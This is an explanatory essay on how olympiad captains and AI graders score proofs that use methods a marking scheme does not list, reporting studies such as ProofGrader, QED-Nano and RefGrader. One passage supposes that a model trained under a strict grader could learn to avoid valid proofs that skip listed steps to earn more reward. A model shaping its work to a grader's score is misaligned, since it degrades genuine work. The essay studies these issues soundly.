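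For example, *n* = 12 fails. Its divisors 2, 3, 4 and 12 contribute four different primes to 2¹² − 1, so the number of divisors of 2¹² − 1 is a product of at least four whole numbers greater than 1. But 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, a product of at most three such numbers. The same comparison rules out every *n* greater than 1 except 6 and the prime powers, for which the number of contributed primes equals the number of prime factors of *n*, counted with repetition. Proving that these two counts must match earns 2 points, and concluding that *n* is 6 or a prime power earns 3.

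| Points | Factorisation list | Zsigmondy list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Writing down the factorisation | Writing down what the theorem gives |
| 2 | One of the factors is a square | The two counts must match |
| 3 | *m* is 1 or 3 | *n* is 6 or a prime power |
| 7 | Complete solution | Complete solution |

Suppose a contestant uses Zsigmondy's theorem to prove that *n* is 6 or a prime power, and then stops. This earns 3 points on the Zsigmondy list. It earns nothing on a literal reading of the factorisation list, because the contestant has not shown that any factor is a square or that *m* is 1 or 3. The contestant receives the higher score, 3. If the captain had written only the factorisation list, a grader who followed it literally would have given the contestant no points.

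Only a short, easy argument separates the two results. If *n* is odd and greater than 1, then 2ⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so it is not a square. It therefore has an even number of divisors, which cannot equal an odd *n*. This rules out powers of odd primes and leaves 6 and the powers of 2, which are cases where *m* is 3 or 1. With this extra step, the contestant would earn 3 points instead of 0 on the factorisation list alone, although the step earns nothing by itself because the rubric gives no points for showing that odd *n* fail.

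A contestant who makes progress by both methods cannot add the points from each. Someone who proves that one factor is a square and also that the two counts match would get 2 points, not 4. Deductions aren't added together in this rubric either, so a complete solution loses only the largest one. For example, a solver who never mentions that the listed values of *n* work loses 1 point, but one who forgets only *n* = 1 loses nothing.

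A complete proof earns 7 by any route. If it uses neither factorisation nor Zsigmondy's theorem, the captain has to check that each step is valid, but does not have to match it to items on the lists. An incomplete proof by a new route is much harder to score. The captain has to judge how much of the problem it solves, whether the missing part is easy, and which result on the existing lists shows similar progress. The captain might have to finish the proof to find out whether the approach can work. OCR's examiners similarly needed their mark scheme mainly for incorrect solutions.

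### What coordinators can foresee

Captains could avoid some of this difficulty if they knew every approach in advance. Chen's team came close to this for Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO. In the problem, a snail called Turbo must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. If Turbo meets a monster, the attempt ends and the snail starts again from the top, remembering where the monster was. Contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is three.

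Turbo can use the first attempt to find the monster in the second row. If this monster is not at either edge, Turbo can pass it on the left or the right, move underneath it and follow its column to the bottom, since that column has no other monsters. The next row has only one monster, which can block at most one of the two ways round, so Turbo needs no more than two further attempts.

If the monster is at an edge, Turbo has only one way round it. On the second attempt, Turbo goes down the grid in a staircase pattern. If Turbo meets another monster, the rest of that row must be safe, and so must the column below the monster at the edge. On the third attempt, Turbo follows the staircase again, turns along the safe row and then goes down the safe column.

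The coordinators worked out essentially all the strategies that need only three attempts. They described these strategies using a region of the grid they called the "happy triangle", which generalizes the distinction between monsters at the edge and elsewhere. Because every correct strategy had to fit this description, they could plan for solutions they had not seen.

The scheme had items labelled A to K, but two decided the score of almost every script. Items G and H were worth 1 point each, G for the idea of passing a monster on either side and H for the idea of using two monsters to find a safe path behind the upper one. The coordinators struggled to define these ideas in wording that covered every possible solution and was still easy to read. They chose precise but clumsy wording and added an appendix with figures, which Chen used to explain the items to leaders.

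Most scripts received 0, 1 or 7 points. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for one country, the six contestants scored 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 and 0 on the problem. Some cases were difficult, but because of the classification, coordinators rarely had to invent a score for an approach they had not considered. It probably also helped that most correct solutions were close to the official one.

Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO was less predictable. It concerns functions *f* from the positive integers to the positive integers for which *f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all positive integers *a* and *b*. Contestants must find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every such *f* and every positive integer *n*. The answer is 4. A complete solution has to prove that *f*(*n*) can't exceed 4*n* and give an example showing that no smaller constant works.

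Nearly all correct solutions passed through the same main steps, and Chen thought the points for them were reasonable. But the scheme did not prepare the coordinators well for three situations that arose:

- Some contestants proved that *f*(*p*) = 1 for large prime numbers *p*, but only under an additional assumption, such as that *f* takes the value 1 at some number greater than 1.
- Some gave too small a value for *c* because of a minor, fixable mistake in counting how many times 2 divides a number.
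- Some gave an example that worked except for *f*(2) = 8.

The last mistake is easy to make because a valid example can have *f*(*n*) = 4*n* when *n* is 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of 2, and continuing the pattern down to 2 gives *f*(2) = 8. But when *a* and *b* are both 2, the condition requires *f*(2) to divide 4, so *f*(2) cannot be 8. Changing this one value would fix the example.

Each of these three cases is a flawed or incomplete version of a method the coordinators already knew, and they had to decide how many marks to take off. They had also spent a long time discussing a deduction that, as far as Chen knows, they never needed. Even experienced coordinators who had solved the problem themselves could not reliably predict which mistakes contestants would make.

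The USEMO has an advantage over the IMO here because its captains finish the rubric after the contest, whereas the IMO Jury has to approve the scheme before anyone has written a solution. The USEMO captains draft the rubric in the first days of the following week, try it on a few randomly selected scripts when these become available, and declare it ready by Friday. An approach that several contestants used therefore has a good chance of getting its own list in the rubric.

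### Unfinished calculations

Contestants can solve many geometry problems by assigning coordinates to the points and using algebra, which olympiad students call "bashing". A complete and correct calculation earns full marks, however long or ugly it is. An unfinished one usually earns nothing for the calculation itself, though the contestant may get points for geometric facts established along the way. In the rubric for Problem 1 of the 2019 USEMO, for example, Chen tells graders to judge incomplete computational solutions only by their geometric content.

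An unfinished solution by classical geometry can earn points for its intermediate results because a geometric lemma often reduces the problem to a simpler one. A contestant can write down coordinates and equations for many problems, but this may not make the remaining work any easier. If the difficulty lies in the algebra, a contestant who has only set it up has not yet dealt with it, so withholding points for the setup need not penalize the choice of method.

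*Against exploitable rubrics* (Chen, 2024) compares two contestants, Alice and Bob, who both see that coordinates could solve a problem in principle. Alice realises that the calculation is too long to finish and abandons it. Bob starts anyway, gives up after five pages, and writes that simplifying gives the desired result. Chen thinks that a marking scheme should not reward Bob over Alice, because otherwise coaches would have to teach students to write down a coordinate setup for every geometry problem, even when they had no prospect of completing it.

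The argument is part of a wider case against what Chen calls exploitable rubrics. A rubric is exploitable if knowing it would encourage contestants to do something other than solve as many problems as possible. They might check special cases or look for easy observations that resemble items on past schemes. Chen's example is an item from Problem 2 of the 2018 IMO, which awarded 1 point for proving that a term of the sequence could not be zero. A coach who saw it would have to tell students that such remarks can earn points. This advice remains useful because schemes tend to resemble those of earlier years.

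Strict partial credit also affects the ranking. Suppose Alice solves Problems 1 and 2 completely and scores 14. Bob solves Problems 1 and 3 and gets 5 points for incomplete work on Problem 2, so he scores 19. Both solved two problems, but Bob is 5 points ahead because one captain marked his incomplete work generously. If incomplete solutions earn at most 2 points, Bob scores no more than 16.

A low limit on partial credit also reduces the damage when a list omits an approach. If an unfinished solution can earn at most 2 points, a contestant using an unlisted approach can lose no more than 2 for it. Under an additive scheme, which divides all 7 points among separate items, a contestant who has almost finished by an unlisted route could lose 5 or 6. Chen reports that IMO schemes have become increasingly additive.

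However, the limit replaces one difficulty with another. Where graders give either 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7, their most important decision is whether a script essentially solves the problem. This decision is worth at least 3 points, and it may be hard when an unfamiliar proof has a gap or a long calculation has an error near the end. If the error is easy to repair, the contestant has almost solved the problem, and a rule against unfinished calculations should not reduce the score to zero. Chen's defence is convincing for someone like Bob, who stopped before the main work, but much less so for a contestant who did most of it.

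The usual argument for generous marking schemes is that they encourage students who solve few problems. Chen partly accepts this and grudgingly allows easier points on Problems 1 and 4, the first problems of each day. Chen would prefer to add another easy problem to each day, giving weaker students another chance to solve one completely. But the IMO is unlikely to change its format, and meanwhile a student who makes real progress but receives 0 learns little from the score about how far they got.

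Competitions differ in how generously they mark. Chen describes American olympiads as among the strictest, and the IMO and the Romanian Master of Mathematics as more generous. The British olympiad uses separate schemes for solved and unsolved scripts on some problems but promises always to reward progress. The IMC went further on Problem 7, where a contestant could earn 1 point for an "inspiring picture", such as an hourglass with its corners labelled in the right order. The picture contains the idea behind the geometric solution, even if the contestant proves nothing about it. Chen would probably object that contestants may learn to draw pictures in the hope of a point, though only those with no other points could earn it.

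The USA Mathematical Talent Search (USAMTS), another American contest, has let graders use more judgement. One of its older rubrics, for a problem about convex polyhedra, offered 3 points for a particular contradiction and 1 or 2 points for constructive progress, depending on its quality. As an example, the rubric listed one observation that was enough for 1 point.

Contests can also show students what a good calculation looks like. USAMTS's *Round 2 Grading Rubric* for 2020–21 includes a second official solution that uses complex numbers, another way of turning geometry into algebra. A grader modelled it on several students' scripts, and the organisers added it to show what a valid calculation requires and how much detail to include. Such an example makes students who finish a calculation less likely to lose points for leaving out steps, though it doesn't give any points to an unfinished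 one.

### Special prizes for outstanding solutions

An original solution to an IMO problem cannot score more than 7 points. The Jury can award a special prize for a solution it considers outstanding, but the prize does not affect the contestant's score. The chief coordinator proposes candidates, and the Jury decides after the contest. The regulations do not define "outstanding" or require the solution to differ from the official one.

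Special prizes became rare after the mid-1980s, though records differ on how many were awarded. The chapter *Results* (2003), in a book on the IMOs from 1986 to 1999, describes them as prizes for particularly elegant solutions and reports them only in 1986 and 1995. The IMO's website lists Joseph Keane as a winner in 1986 and Nikolay Nikolov as one in 1995. But it also lists a winner in 1988, Emanouil Atanassov of Bulgaria, who received 7 points on the notoriously difficult Problem 6. The 1988 entry is probably correct, since it names the winner and other accounts also mention the prize.

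Atanassov scored 31 out of 42 overall, which earned him a silver medal. The special prize can therefore go to a contestant whose total score does not stand out. It can also distinguish between contestants with identical scores. In 2005, 16 contestants had perfect scores, but only Iurie Boreico of Moldova received a special prize, for a solution to Problem 3. In *A Generalization of an Inequality from IMO 2005*, Nikolov (2005) calls it the first such award in ten years.

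The problem gives three positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z* whose product is at least 1, and asks for a proof that

(*x*⁵ − *x*²)/(*x*⁵ + *y*² + *z*²) + (*y*⁵ − *y*²)/(*y*⁵ + *z*² + *x*²) + (*z*⁵ − *z*²)/(*z*⁵ + *x*² + *y*²) ≥ 0.

The three fractions have different denominators, and combining them directly produces a very long expression. Boreico replaced the first denominator with *x*³(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²), which never increases the fraction. If *x* is 1, the fraction stays the same. If *x* is greater than 1, the fraction is positive and the new denominator is larger, so the fraction gets smaller. If *x* is less than 1, the fraction is negative and the new denominator is smaller, so the fraction becomes more negative.

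After cancelling, the new fraction is (*x*² − 1/*x*)/(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²). Since *xyz* is at least 1, 1/*x* is at most *yz*. This leads to the step that the Lean community's *IMO 2005 Q3*, a computer-checked version of the proof, identifies as the key insight:

(*x*⁵ − *x*²)/(*x*⁵ + *y*² + *z*²) ≥ (*x*² − *yz*)/(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²).

The other two fractions have matching bounds with the same denominator. Adding the three bounds gives a numerator of *x*² + *y*² + *z*² − *xy* − *yz* − *zx*, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the numbers and so cannot be negative. Gronau (2005) printed the solution in the magazine of the German Mathematical Society for the enjoyment of readers who might have needed many laborious pages to solve the problem. A correct solution that long would also have earned 7 points.

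## How AI graders apply a marking scheme to a different method

When an olympiad contestant uses a method that the marking scheme doesn't cover, a problem captain reads the proof and decides how many marks it earns. An AI grader has to make the same decision from written instructions. Some developers ask the grader to match the steps of the new proof to the checkpoints in the existing scheme. Others give it a scheme written for the known solution closest to the proof, or score the proof with both a flexible and a fixed rubric and keep the higher mark.

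### Matching steps by the role they play

Ma and colleagues built ProofGrader, which scores proofs in whole points from 0 to 7. A language model reads the problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and the proof, and scores the proof five times. ProofGrader then takes the median. The grading instructions rank four considerations in order of priority: the validity of the mathematics, any constraints in the problem (such as a required final answer), the marking scheme, and the reference solution.

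If a proof uses a different valid method, a policy on alternative approaches requires the grader to "map its steps to equivalent rubric checkpoints", meaning those that play the same logical role, and award their points. The grader must not deduct points because the proof uses other lemmas, reorders steps or takes a correct shortcut, unless the problem forbids this. It also must not penalize a proof for omitting a step its method does not need. Intermediate claims earn credit only if the proof justifies them.

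*QED-Nano*, which describes how a team trained a small language model to write olympiad proofs, adapts this policy and prints some of the team's marking schemes. One is for the problem of counting pairs of grid paths that have no point in common. The first path runs from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the second runs from (2, 0) to (6, 4), and each step moves one unit right or up.

The scheme expects them to count all the pairs and subtract those that meet. There are 70 possible routes for each path, which makes 4,900 pairs. If two paths meet, a solver can swap the parts after their first meeting point. This gives one path from (0, 0) to (6, 4) and another from (2, 0) to (4, 4). Any two paths with these new endpoints must cross, so the swap can always be reversed, and the number of pairs that meet is 210 × 15 = 3,150. The answer is 4,900 − 3,150 = 1,750. The scheme divides the 7 points as follows:

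- 1 point for the total of 4,900;
- 2 points for the idea of swapping the paths;
- 1 point for the new endpoints;
- 1 point for explaining why every such pair crosses;
- 1 point for 3,150;
- 1 point for 1,750.

A solver could also reach the answer without subtracting, by following both paths from one diagonal of the grid to the next and keeping a table of how many ways there are to reach each pair of positions with the first path still to the left of the second. Each path crosses a diagonal only once, so two paths share a point only if they occupy the same position on some diagonal. The completed table gives 1,750. On a literal reading of the scheme, this correct solution earns 1 point, for the final answer, but under ProofGrader's policy it should earn 7.

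Suppose instead that the solver adds incorrectly and gets the wrong total. The table replaces the swap and the argument that justifies it, but the solver never counts all the pairs or the pairs that meet, so nothing in the solution matches the points for 4,900 and 3,150. A grader who requires a match for every item might give only 3 points, while one who sees that only the arithmetic is wrong might give 5 or 6, since the scheme normally deducts 1 point for such an error. The policy works well for complete solutions, but it leaves much of the scoring of incomplete ones to the grader's judgement, as at an olympiad.

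### Schemes that include several routes

The grader has less to work out if the scheme already covers other methods. Ma and colleagues based their instructions for writing schemes on Chen's advice to problem captains. If a problem has more than one legitimate approach, the language model that writes the scheme must give each one its own chain of checkpoints. Only the highest-scoring chain counts, as at the USEMO.

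A scheme in *QED-Nano* for a geometry problem has two chains for awarding points. One uses isogonal conjugates, which are pairs of points related by reflection in the bisectors of a triangle's angles, and the other works directly with angles. However, 4 of the second chain's 7 points are for angle properties that, according to the scheme, are equivalent to the main result of the first. A proof that avoids this result altogether would still be hard to score under either chain.

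Ma and colleagues' experts noticed the same limitation in schemes written by language models. The schemes usually based partial credit on the official solution, and they overlooked approaches that lead to weaker but still meaningful results. For one USEMO problem, a model gave points for steps in the official solution, whereas Chen's own scheme gave points for the strength of the bound a contestant proved, by any method. The experts explained that a model cannot anticipate other strategies without examples, and suggested telling it to offer points for weaker bounds as well.

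This weakness is easy to miss when checking a scheme, because a scheme can describe the official method very well and still not cover a different one. In one round, two experts rated 36 generated schemes from 0 to 3, and both gave 35 of them a 2 or a 3.

### Flexible and strict instructions

Ma and colleagues tested AI graders on ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. The language models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, for a total of 435. Experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7, using the same marking schemes as the AI graders. Two experts independently scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point in 87.5% of cases. The experts could look at an AI-generated judgement before deciding, which may have brought their scores closer to those of an AI grader.

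One experiment kept the scheme and the reference solution the same and changed only the grader's instructions. The flexible version contains the policy on alternative approaches. Ma and colleagues describe the strict version as requiring literal adherence to the scheme, with penalties for deviations, but the strict prompt they print is milder. It instructs the grader to follow the scheme when assigning points, while also noting that other lines of reasoning can be valid.

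| Grader | Instructions | Mean error | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.964 | −0.008 | 0.502 |
| o3 | Strict | 1.095 | −0.304 | 0.457 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.342 | +0.626 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.231 | +0.316 | 0.475 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.367 | +0.762 | 0.476 |
| o4-mini | Strict | 1.266 | +0.396 | 0.443 |

The mean error is the average distance, in points, between the grader's score and the experts' score. The bias is the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score, so a positive figure means the grader was too generous overall. Rank agreement measures how closely the grader's ranking of the three proofs for a problem matches the experts' ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement.

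The mean error was smaller with flexible instructions for o3, and with strict instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Ma and colleagues conclude that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly, but weaker ones need firmer guidance to avoid over-crediting.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that strict instructions just made every grader harsher. They lowered the average score of all three graders by 0.30 to 0.37 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had been too generous, so this brought them closer to the experts. o3's average had been almost exactly right, so the drop made it too harsh. Rank agreement fell for all three, so none became better at telling stronger proofs from weaker ones. A developer with a generous grader could try keeping the flexible instructions and lowering the scores, which might reduce the error without harming the ranking.

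The differences in mean error are small, at 0.10 to 0.13 points. A more important limitation here is that Ma and colleagues do not report separate figures for proofs that used a different method from the reference solution. The instructions should matter most for these proofs.

All three graders are models from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. If Ma and colleagues are right, newer models should handle flexible instructions at least as well as o3 did. But developers who need to grade large numbers of proofs often choose a small, cheap model, so how well weaker graders perform still matters.

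For example, *QED-Nano* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, because it needed a fast grader to score proofs during training. To choose the grader's prompt, the team compared five candidates on 438 solutions that human judges had scored for MathArena, a project that tests language models on recent competition problems. The team measured the grader's error in judging each solution relative to others for the same problem. If the judges gave three solutions 7, 3 and 2 points and the grader gave them 6, 2 and 1, the error would be zero, because the grader was equally harsh on all three.

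By this measure, the error was 1.43 with the flexible instructions and 1.21 with strict ones. The measure ignores uniform changes, so a uniform drop in scores cannot explain this improvement. For this grader, at least, the strict instructions seem to have improved the relative scores, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different graders, proofs and measures, so neither settles the question.

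The strict prompt in *QED-Nano* is also an odd test of strictness. It still requires the grader to match the steps of a different method to equivalent checkpoints, but it adds an instruction to "auto-penalize" the omission of a step in the scheme. The flexible prompt instead forbids penalizing the omission of an unnecessary step. Under the strict prompt, a grader using the table of paths would have to award points for equivalent steps and also deduct points for the missing ones. The most literal of the five prompts, which requires the grader to follow the scheme exactly and every solution to follow its steps, had the largest error, 1.57, so literal adherence alone does not explain the better result.

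The grader's instructions may also affect what a model learns. The team appears to have used the strict prompt in training. A model trained this way could get less reward for valid proofs that skip listed steps, and so learn to avoid such proofs. *QED-Nano* does not test whether this happened.

### Grading without a scheme

Ma and colleagues also tested grading without a marking scheme, which might seem fairer to unexpected methods because the grader has no scheme to penalize them for departing from. The table gives the mean error, with the bias in brackets.

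| Grader | Scheme and reference solution | Scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 (−0.008) | 1.069 (−0.381) | 1.330 (+0.478) | 1.680 (+0.924) |
| GPT-5 | 1.055 (+0.295) | 1.018 (−0.175) | 1.400 (+0.799) | 1.708 (+1.034) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 (+0.626) | 1.142 (+0.151) | 1.910 (+1.285) | 2.107 (+1.496) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 (+0.732) | 1.298 (+0.422) | 2.736 (+2.450) | 2.842 (+2.581) |

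Without the scheme, every grader was less accurate and more generous, mainly toward bad proofs. When o3 had neither a scheme nor a reference solution, it gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Good proofs, worth 5 to 7 points, scored 0.8 points lower than when o3 had both. Removing the scheme therefore did not generally help valid work, though Ma and colleagues again do not say how valid proofs by other methods were scored.

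In one case, o3 accepted a proof of a Putnam problem as essentially correct and gave it 7 points. When it was also given the marking scheme and the reference solution, o3 found that an inequality in the proof fails for some values, and gave it 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most, and found that 16 were presented in a sophisticated way but had a fundamental logical error.

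A marking scheme usually helps graders recognise bad proofs, but it can also lead them to overrate one. The AI grader in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* gave one flawed proof too high a mark only when it had the full marking materials.

In the scheme-only column, graders were told to follow the scheme exactly, while graders with both documents had the flexible instructions. The comparison therefore changes both the documents and the instructions, so the lower scores with the scheme alone may be due to the stricter wording.

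Accuracy also depended on which scheme the grader had. When Ma and colleagues replaced the schemes the experts had used with new ones that the same model wrote from the same instructions, the mean error for o3 rose from 0.964 to 1.156. They had told the experts not to treat the schemes as checklists, but the experts' scores still seem to reflect the particular scheme they were given. An incomplete proof by an unexpected route may therefore have no single correct score.

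### Where ProofGrader goes wrong

ProofGrader has a mean error of 0.926. It over-credited 10.8% of proofs by more than one point and under-credited 12.2%. Ma and colleagues examined 50 of the proofs with large grading errors to find the causes.

Some under-credited proofs began with a mistake that the solver later corrected. DeepSeek-R1 began one proof with wrong equations, then started over and solved the problem. A human grader judges the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the failed attempt. This can lower the scores of solvers who try several methods before finding one that works. ProofGrader also sometimes penalized a single flaw twice, by withholding credit for several checkpoints and then applying a general deduction for a major error.

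In other cases, ProofGrader required too much detail. In one, o3's solution to a geometry problem used a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled one point, and ProofGrader then treated all the later statements about angles and lines as unjustified. Algebra and geometry each accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

When a proof received too much credit, it was often because it resembled the marking scheme. Some proofs had the expected sections, lemmas and final condition, but their central claim was false. ProofGrader could also give too much credit to an unusual method. For one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a height function but never checked that certain paths did not cross, which the proof required. ProofGrader rewarded the structure of the argument anyway.

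The errors also varied with the solver. In a single grading run, o3 gave its own proofs 0.37 points too few on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs 0.31 points too many. A comparison of the two models would be wrong by 0.68 points out of 7, although the grader's bias across the whole dataset was close to zero. Ma and colleagues do not say whether the two models used different methods, so the difference may have another cause.

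### Building a scheme from the closest solution

A grader can start from a solution that resembles the one it has to mark, instead of applying one scheme to every method. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) argue in *RefGrader* that this is especially useful for partial credit. A grader that can solve a problem, but not by the method the contestant tried, cannot easily tell how much of the work remains.

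They collected many solutions to each problem from AoPS, an online forum for competition mathematics. A language model then works through five stages:

1. It lists two to five main steps in each forum solution, groups the solutions that have the same main steps in the same order, and chooses a short, clear solution to represent each group.
2. It lists the main steps in the contestant's solution and finds the most similar group.
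3. It divides that group's solution into main steps and smaller sub-steps.
4. It writes a marking scheme that distributes 7 points among the main steps.
5. It looks for errors in the contestant's solution and scores it with the scheme.

The first, third and fourth stages do not depend on the contestant, so the grader can do them once and reuse the results.

The 2021 USEMO problem about the divisors of 2ⁿ − 1 shows how this could help. Suppose the forum solutions form one group that uses factorisation and another that uses Zsigmondy's theorem. The contestant's unfinished proof used Zsigmondy's theorem, so the grader should match it with the second group. It would then compare the proof with a scheme for the same method. A captain with only the factorisation list could not do this.

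The matching rules work less well for a method that is new to the forum. The grader compares solutions by how many main steps they share from the beginning. It breaks a tie by counting the steps they share in the same order anywhere in the solution, and if the tie remains, it takes the group listed first. It has to choose a group even if none fits. A proof that has no step in common with either USEMO group would therefore get the scheme for whichever group is listed first.

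The emphasis on opening steps can also produce a poor match. Suppose a contestant's main steps are P, Q and R. One group has the steps P, X and Y, and another has Q and R. A grader that follows the rules literally chooses the first group because it also begins with P, even though the second group shares two steps with the contestant's solution.

Mahdavi and colleagues give the grader further rules for steps that differ from those in the scheme. An alternative main step must provide an equivalent insight into the problem, and the contestant's later steps must still follow from it. It must not contradict facts in the reference solution, a rule that is safe only if the reference is correct. The contestant must also justify the step completely. "Incomplete alternative main steps receive no credit", even if the central idea is right.

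This last rule treats equivalent progress unequally. If a main step in the scheme is worth 3 points and has three sub-steps, the instructions for writing schemes suggest that a contestant who completes the first two might get 2 points. A contestant who completes as much of an alternative step gets nothing. The rule saves the grader from guessing whether an unfamiliar idea would work, much like the olympiad rule about unfinished calculations. But it withholds credit in the cases for which Mahdavi and colleagues wanted a better method.

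One version of the system avoids part of this problem with a scheme that lists milestones, the facts a solution has to establish, without saying how to establish them. For example, it replaces "apply AM-GM", which names a particular inequality, with a requirement to find a lower bound. Another version gives more points to main steps that are harder to discover, and a hybrid does both.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested all the versions with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. One dataset, from MathArena, had solutions by various language models to problems from the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad. The other had 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the IMO shortlists, from which the contest problems are chosen. The table shows mean errors on the 0 to 7 scale.

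| Version | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single grading call, no reference solution | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Scheme from the closest solution | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Scheme weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Scheme with milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Hybrid | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The single call did worse on MathArena than giving every solution the average score, which would have produced an error of 1.87. The grader could recognise complete solutions but rarely gave fewer than 3 points, so it could not distinguish some progress from none. Adding only a similar reference solution hardly reduced the error on MathArena, and most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. Averaging several runs of the same version generally brought no consistent gain, so the extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement.

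The milestones helped further, but this is only weak evidence that describing results instead of methods makes grading fairer, because weighting the steps by difficulty helped about as much and still follows the reference solution's method. Combining the two worked worse than either alone. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that they conflict because the difficulty scores are tied to the steps of a particular solution, while the milestones are not.

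The experiment also does not show whether the matching itself helps. No version used a scheme from a randomly chosen solution or from the official one, so the benefit may come from having any good scheme. Like Ma and colleagues, Mahdavi and colleagues do not report separate results for unusual methods.

### Taking the higher of two marks

Yu and colleagues needed a system for university calculus quizzes, where answers are shorter but are handwritten and number in the thousands. Their system converts each answer to text, and a language model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, then scores it in two separate calls. One uses the fixed rubric of required steps, and the other uses the flexible rubric, which also credits uncommon approaches. The AI-generated score is the higher of the two, but the teaching assistants' scores remained the official grades.

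This resembles the olympiad practice of scoring a script on several lists and taking the best result, except that the olympiad lists describe different methods, while these two rubrics apply different standards to the same method. The flexible rubric sometimes produced a lower score than the fixed one when individual steps were correct but did not fit together or led to a wrong number.

Yu and colleagues compared the options on two quizzes in each of two courses, chosen because their harder problems allowed a wider range of methods. They used the teaching assistants' scores as the standard. In all four comparisons, taking the higher mark gave a smaller mean error than using either rubric alone.

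This result depends on which errors are common, because taking the higher mark can correct an unfairly low score but not an unfairly high one. It will therefore do best where graders mostly err by being too harsh. Yu and colleagues saw this harshness when the grader deducted marks for presentation and when it misread a correct final answer because the answer box gave little context. They had already told the grader not to penalize harmless false starts, the problem Ma and colleagues found in ProofGrader.

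The teaching assistants' scores are also an imperfect standard. The assistants used a different rubric, designed for quick marking, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that assistants' grading can be inconsistent. The comparison shows that the higher mark was closer to normal practice in these courses, though not how often an uncommon but valid solution received the credit it deserved.

### When discretion reduces errors

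A short calculation shows when it is worth letting a grader credit methods that the scheme does not list. It covers only unanticipated solutions and assumes that each is either valid or invalid. A share *p* of them are valid, and the grader accepts valid ones at rate *t* and invalid ones at rate *f*.

If the grader refuses them all, it is wrong about every valid solution, so its error rate is *p*. If it uses discretion, it wrongly rejects some valid solutions and wrongly accepts some invalid ones. Its error rate is then

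*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Discretion produces fewer errors when this is less than *p*, which simplifies to

*pt* > (1 − *p*)*f*

The left side is the share of solutions that discretion correctly rescues, and the right side is the share that it wrongly accepts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of unanticipated solutions are valid and the grader accepts 80% of those. Refusing all unanticipated solutions gives an error rate of 20%. Letting the grader decide lowers the error rate to 12% if it accepts 10% of the invalid solutions, but raises it to 24% if it accepts 25% of them. The two policies have the same error rate when the grader accepts 20% of invalid solutions. To make this comparison with real numbers, a developer would need to measure *t* and *f* on solutions that use unexpected methods, and none of the experiments above reports them.

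The calculation helps explain why the same instructions can suit one setting and not another. Discretion needs a much more careful grader when most unusual solutions are wrong. When half of them are valid, discretion works better than refusal as long as the grader accepts valid solutions more often than invalid ones. In ProofBench, even the strongest model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. As solvers improve, the share of their unusual solutions that are valid should rise, and refusing to consider such solutions will more often deny credit to valid work.

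The same comparison works for strict and flexible instructions. Flexible instructions will usually raise both *t* and *f*. They reduce the total number of errors if they accept more extra valid solutions than extra invalid ones. A developer should give the invalid ones more weight when over-crediting does more harm than under-crediting, as it might when a model learns from the scores.

Taking the higher of two marks also raises the acceptance rates for both valid and invalid solutions. Suppose that two rubrics each accept 80% of valid solutions and 10% of invalid ones, and that their errors are independent. At least one of them will accept 96% of the valid solutions and 19% of the invalid ones. If half the solutions are valid, the error rate falls from 15% with one rubric to 11.5% with two. If only 20% are valid, it rises from 12% to 16%. A rule that reduces errors in a calculus course, where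 many students solve the problem, might therefore increase them in a hard olympiad.

A grader can also pass uncertain cases to a person. For some difficult questions, Yu and colleagues run a stronger model, o3-mini, three times and flag the answer for human review if exactly one run gives full marks. This could also help the weaker grader in the illustration, which accepts 80% of valid solutions and 25% of invalid ones. Suppose it judges each solution twice, with independent errors, and a person decides correctly whenever the two judgements differ. The error rate would fall from 24% to about 6%, but the person would have to read 36% of the solutions.

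Repeated judgements by the same model are unlikely to be independent. The AI grader that overrated the flawed olympiad proof gave it the same score every time, so a rule based on disagreement between runs would not have sent it to a person.

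## When graders trust the reference solution too much

A grader with a reference solution can work out whether an answer is right and use the reference as a check, or it can compare the answer with the reference and do nothing more. Comparing is quicker and usually gives the same mark. But if the reference is wrong, or gives only one of several acceptable answers, a grader that only compares will reject valid work.

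Some developers instruct graders to trust the reference answer. *SAGE* (2026), a system that generates questions for AI search tools, prompts its grader to focus only on whether the answers match, without trying to solve the problem or arguing for a different answer. *No Free Labels* (2025), a study of AI graders that includes questions on business and finance, used a prompt stating that the reference is always correct. Its human annotators also had to grade as if the reference were right, even when they found and noted an error in it.

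Such rules stop a weak grader from replacing a correct reference with its own mistake. They are risky because, according to audits of benchmarks, some references are wrong.

### False solutions to physics questions

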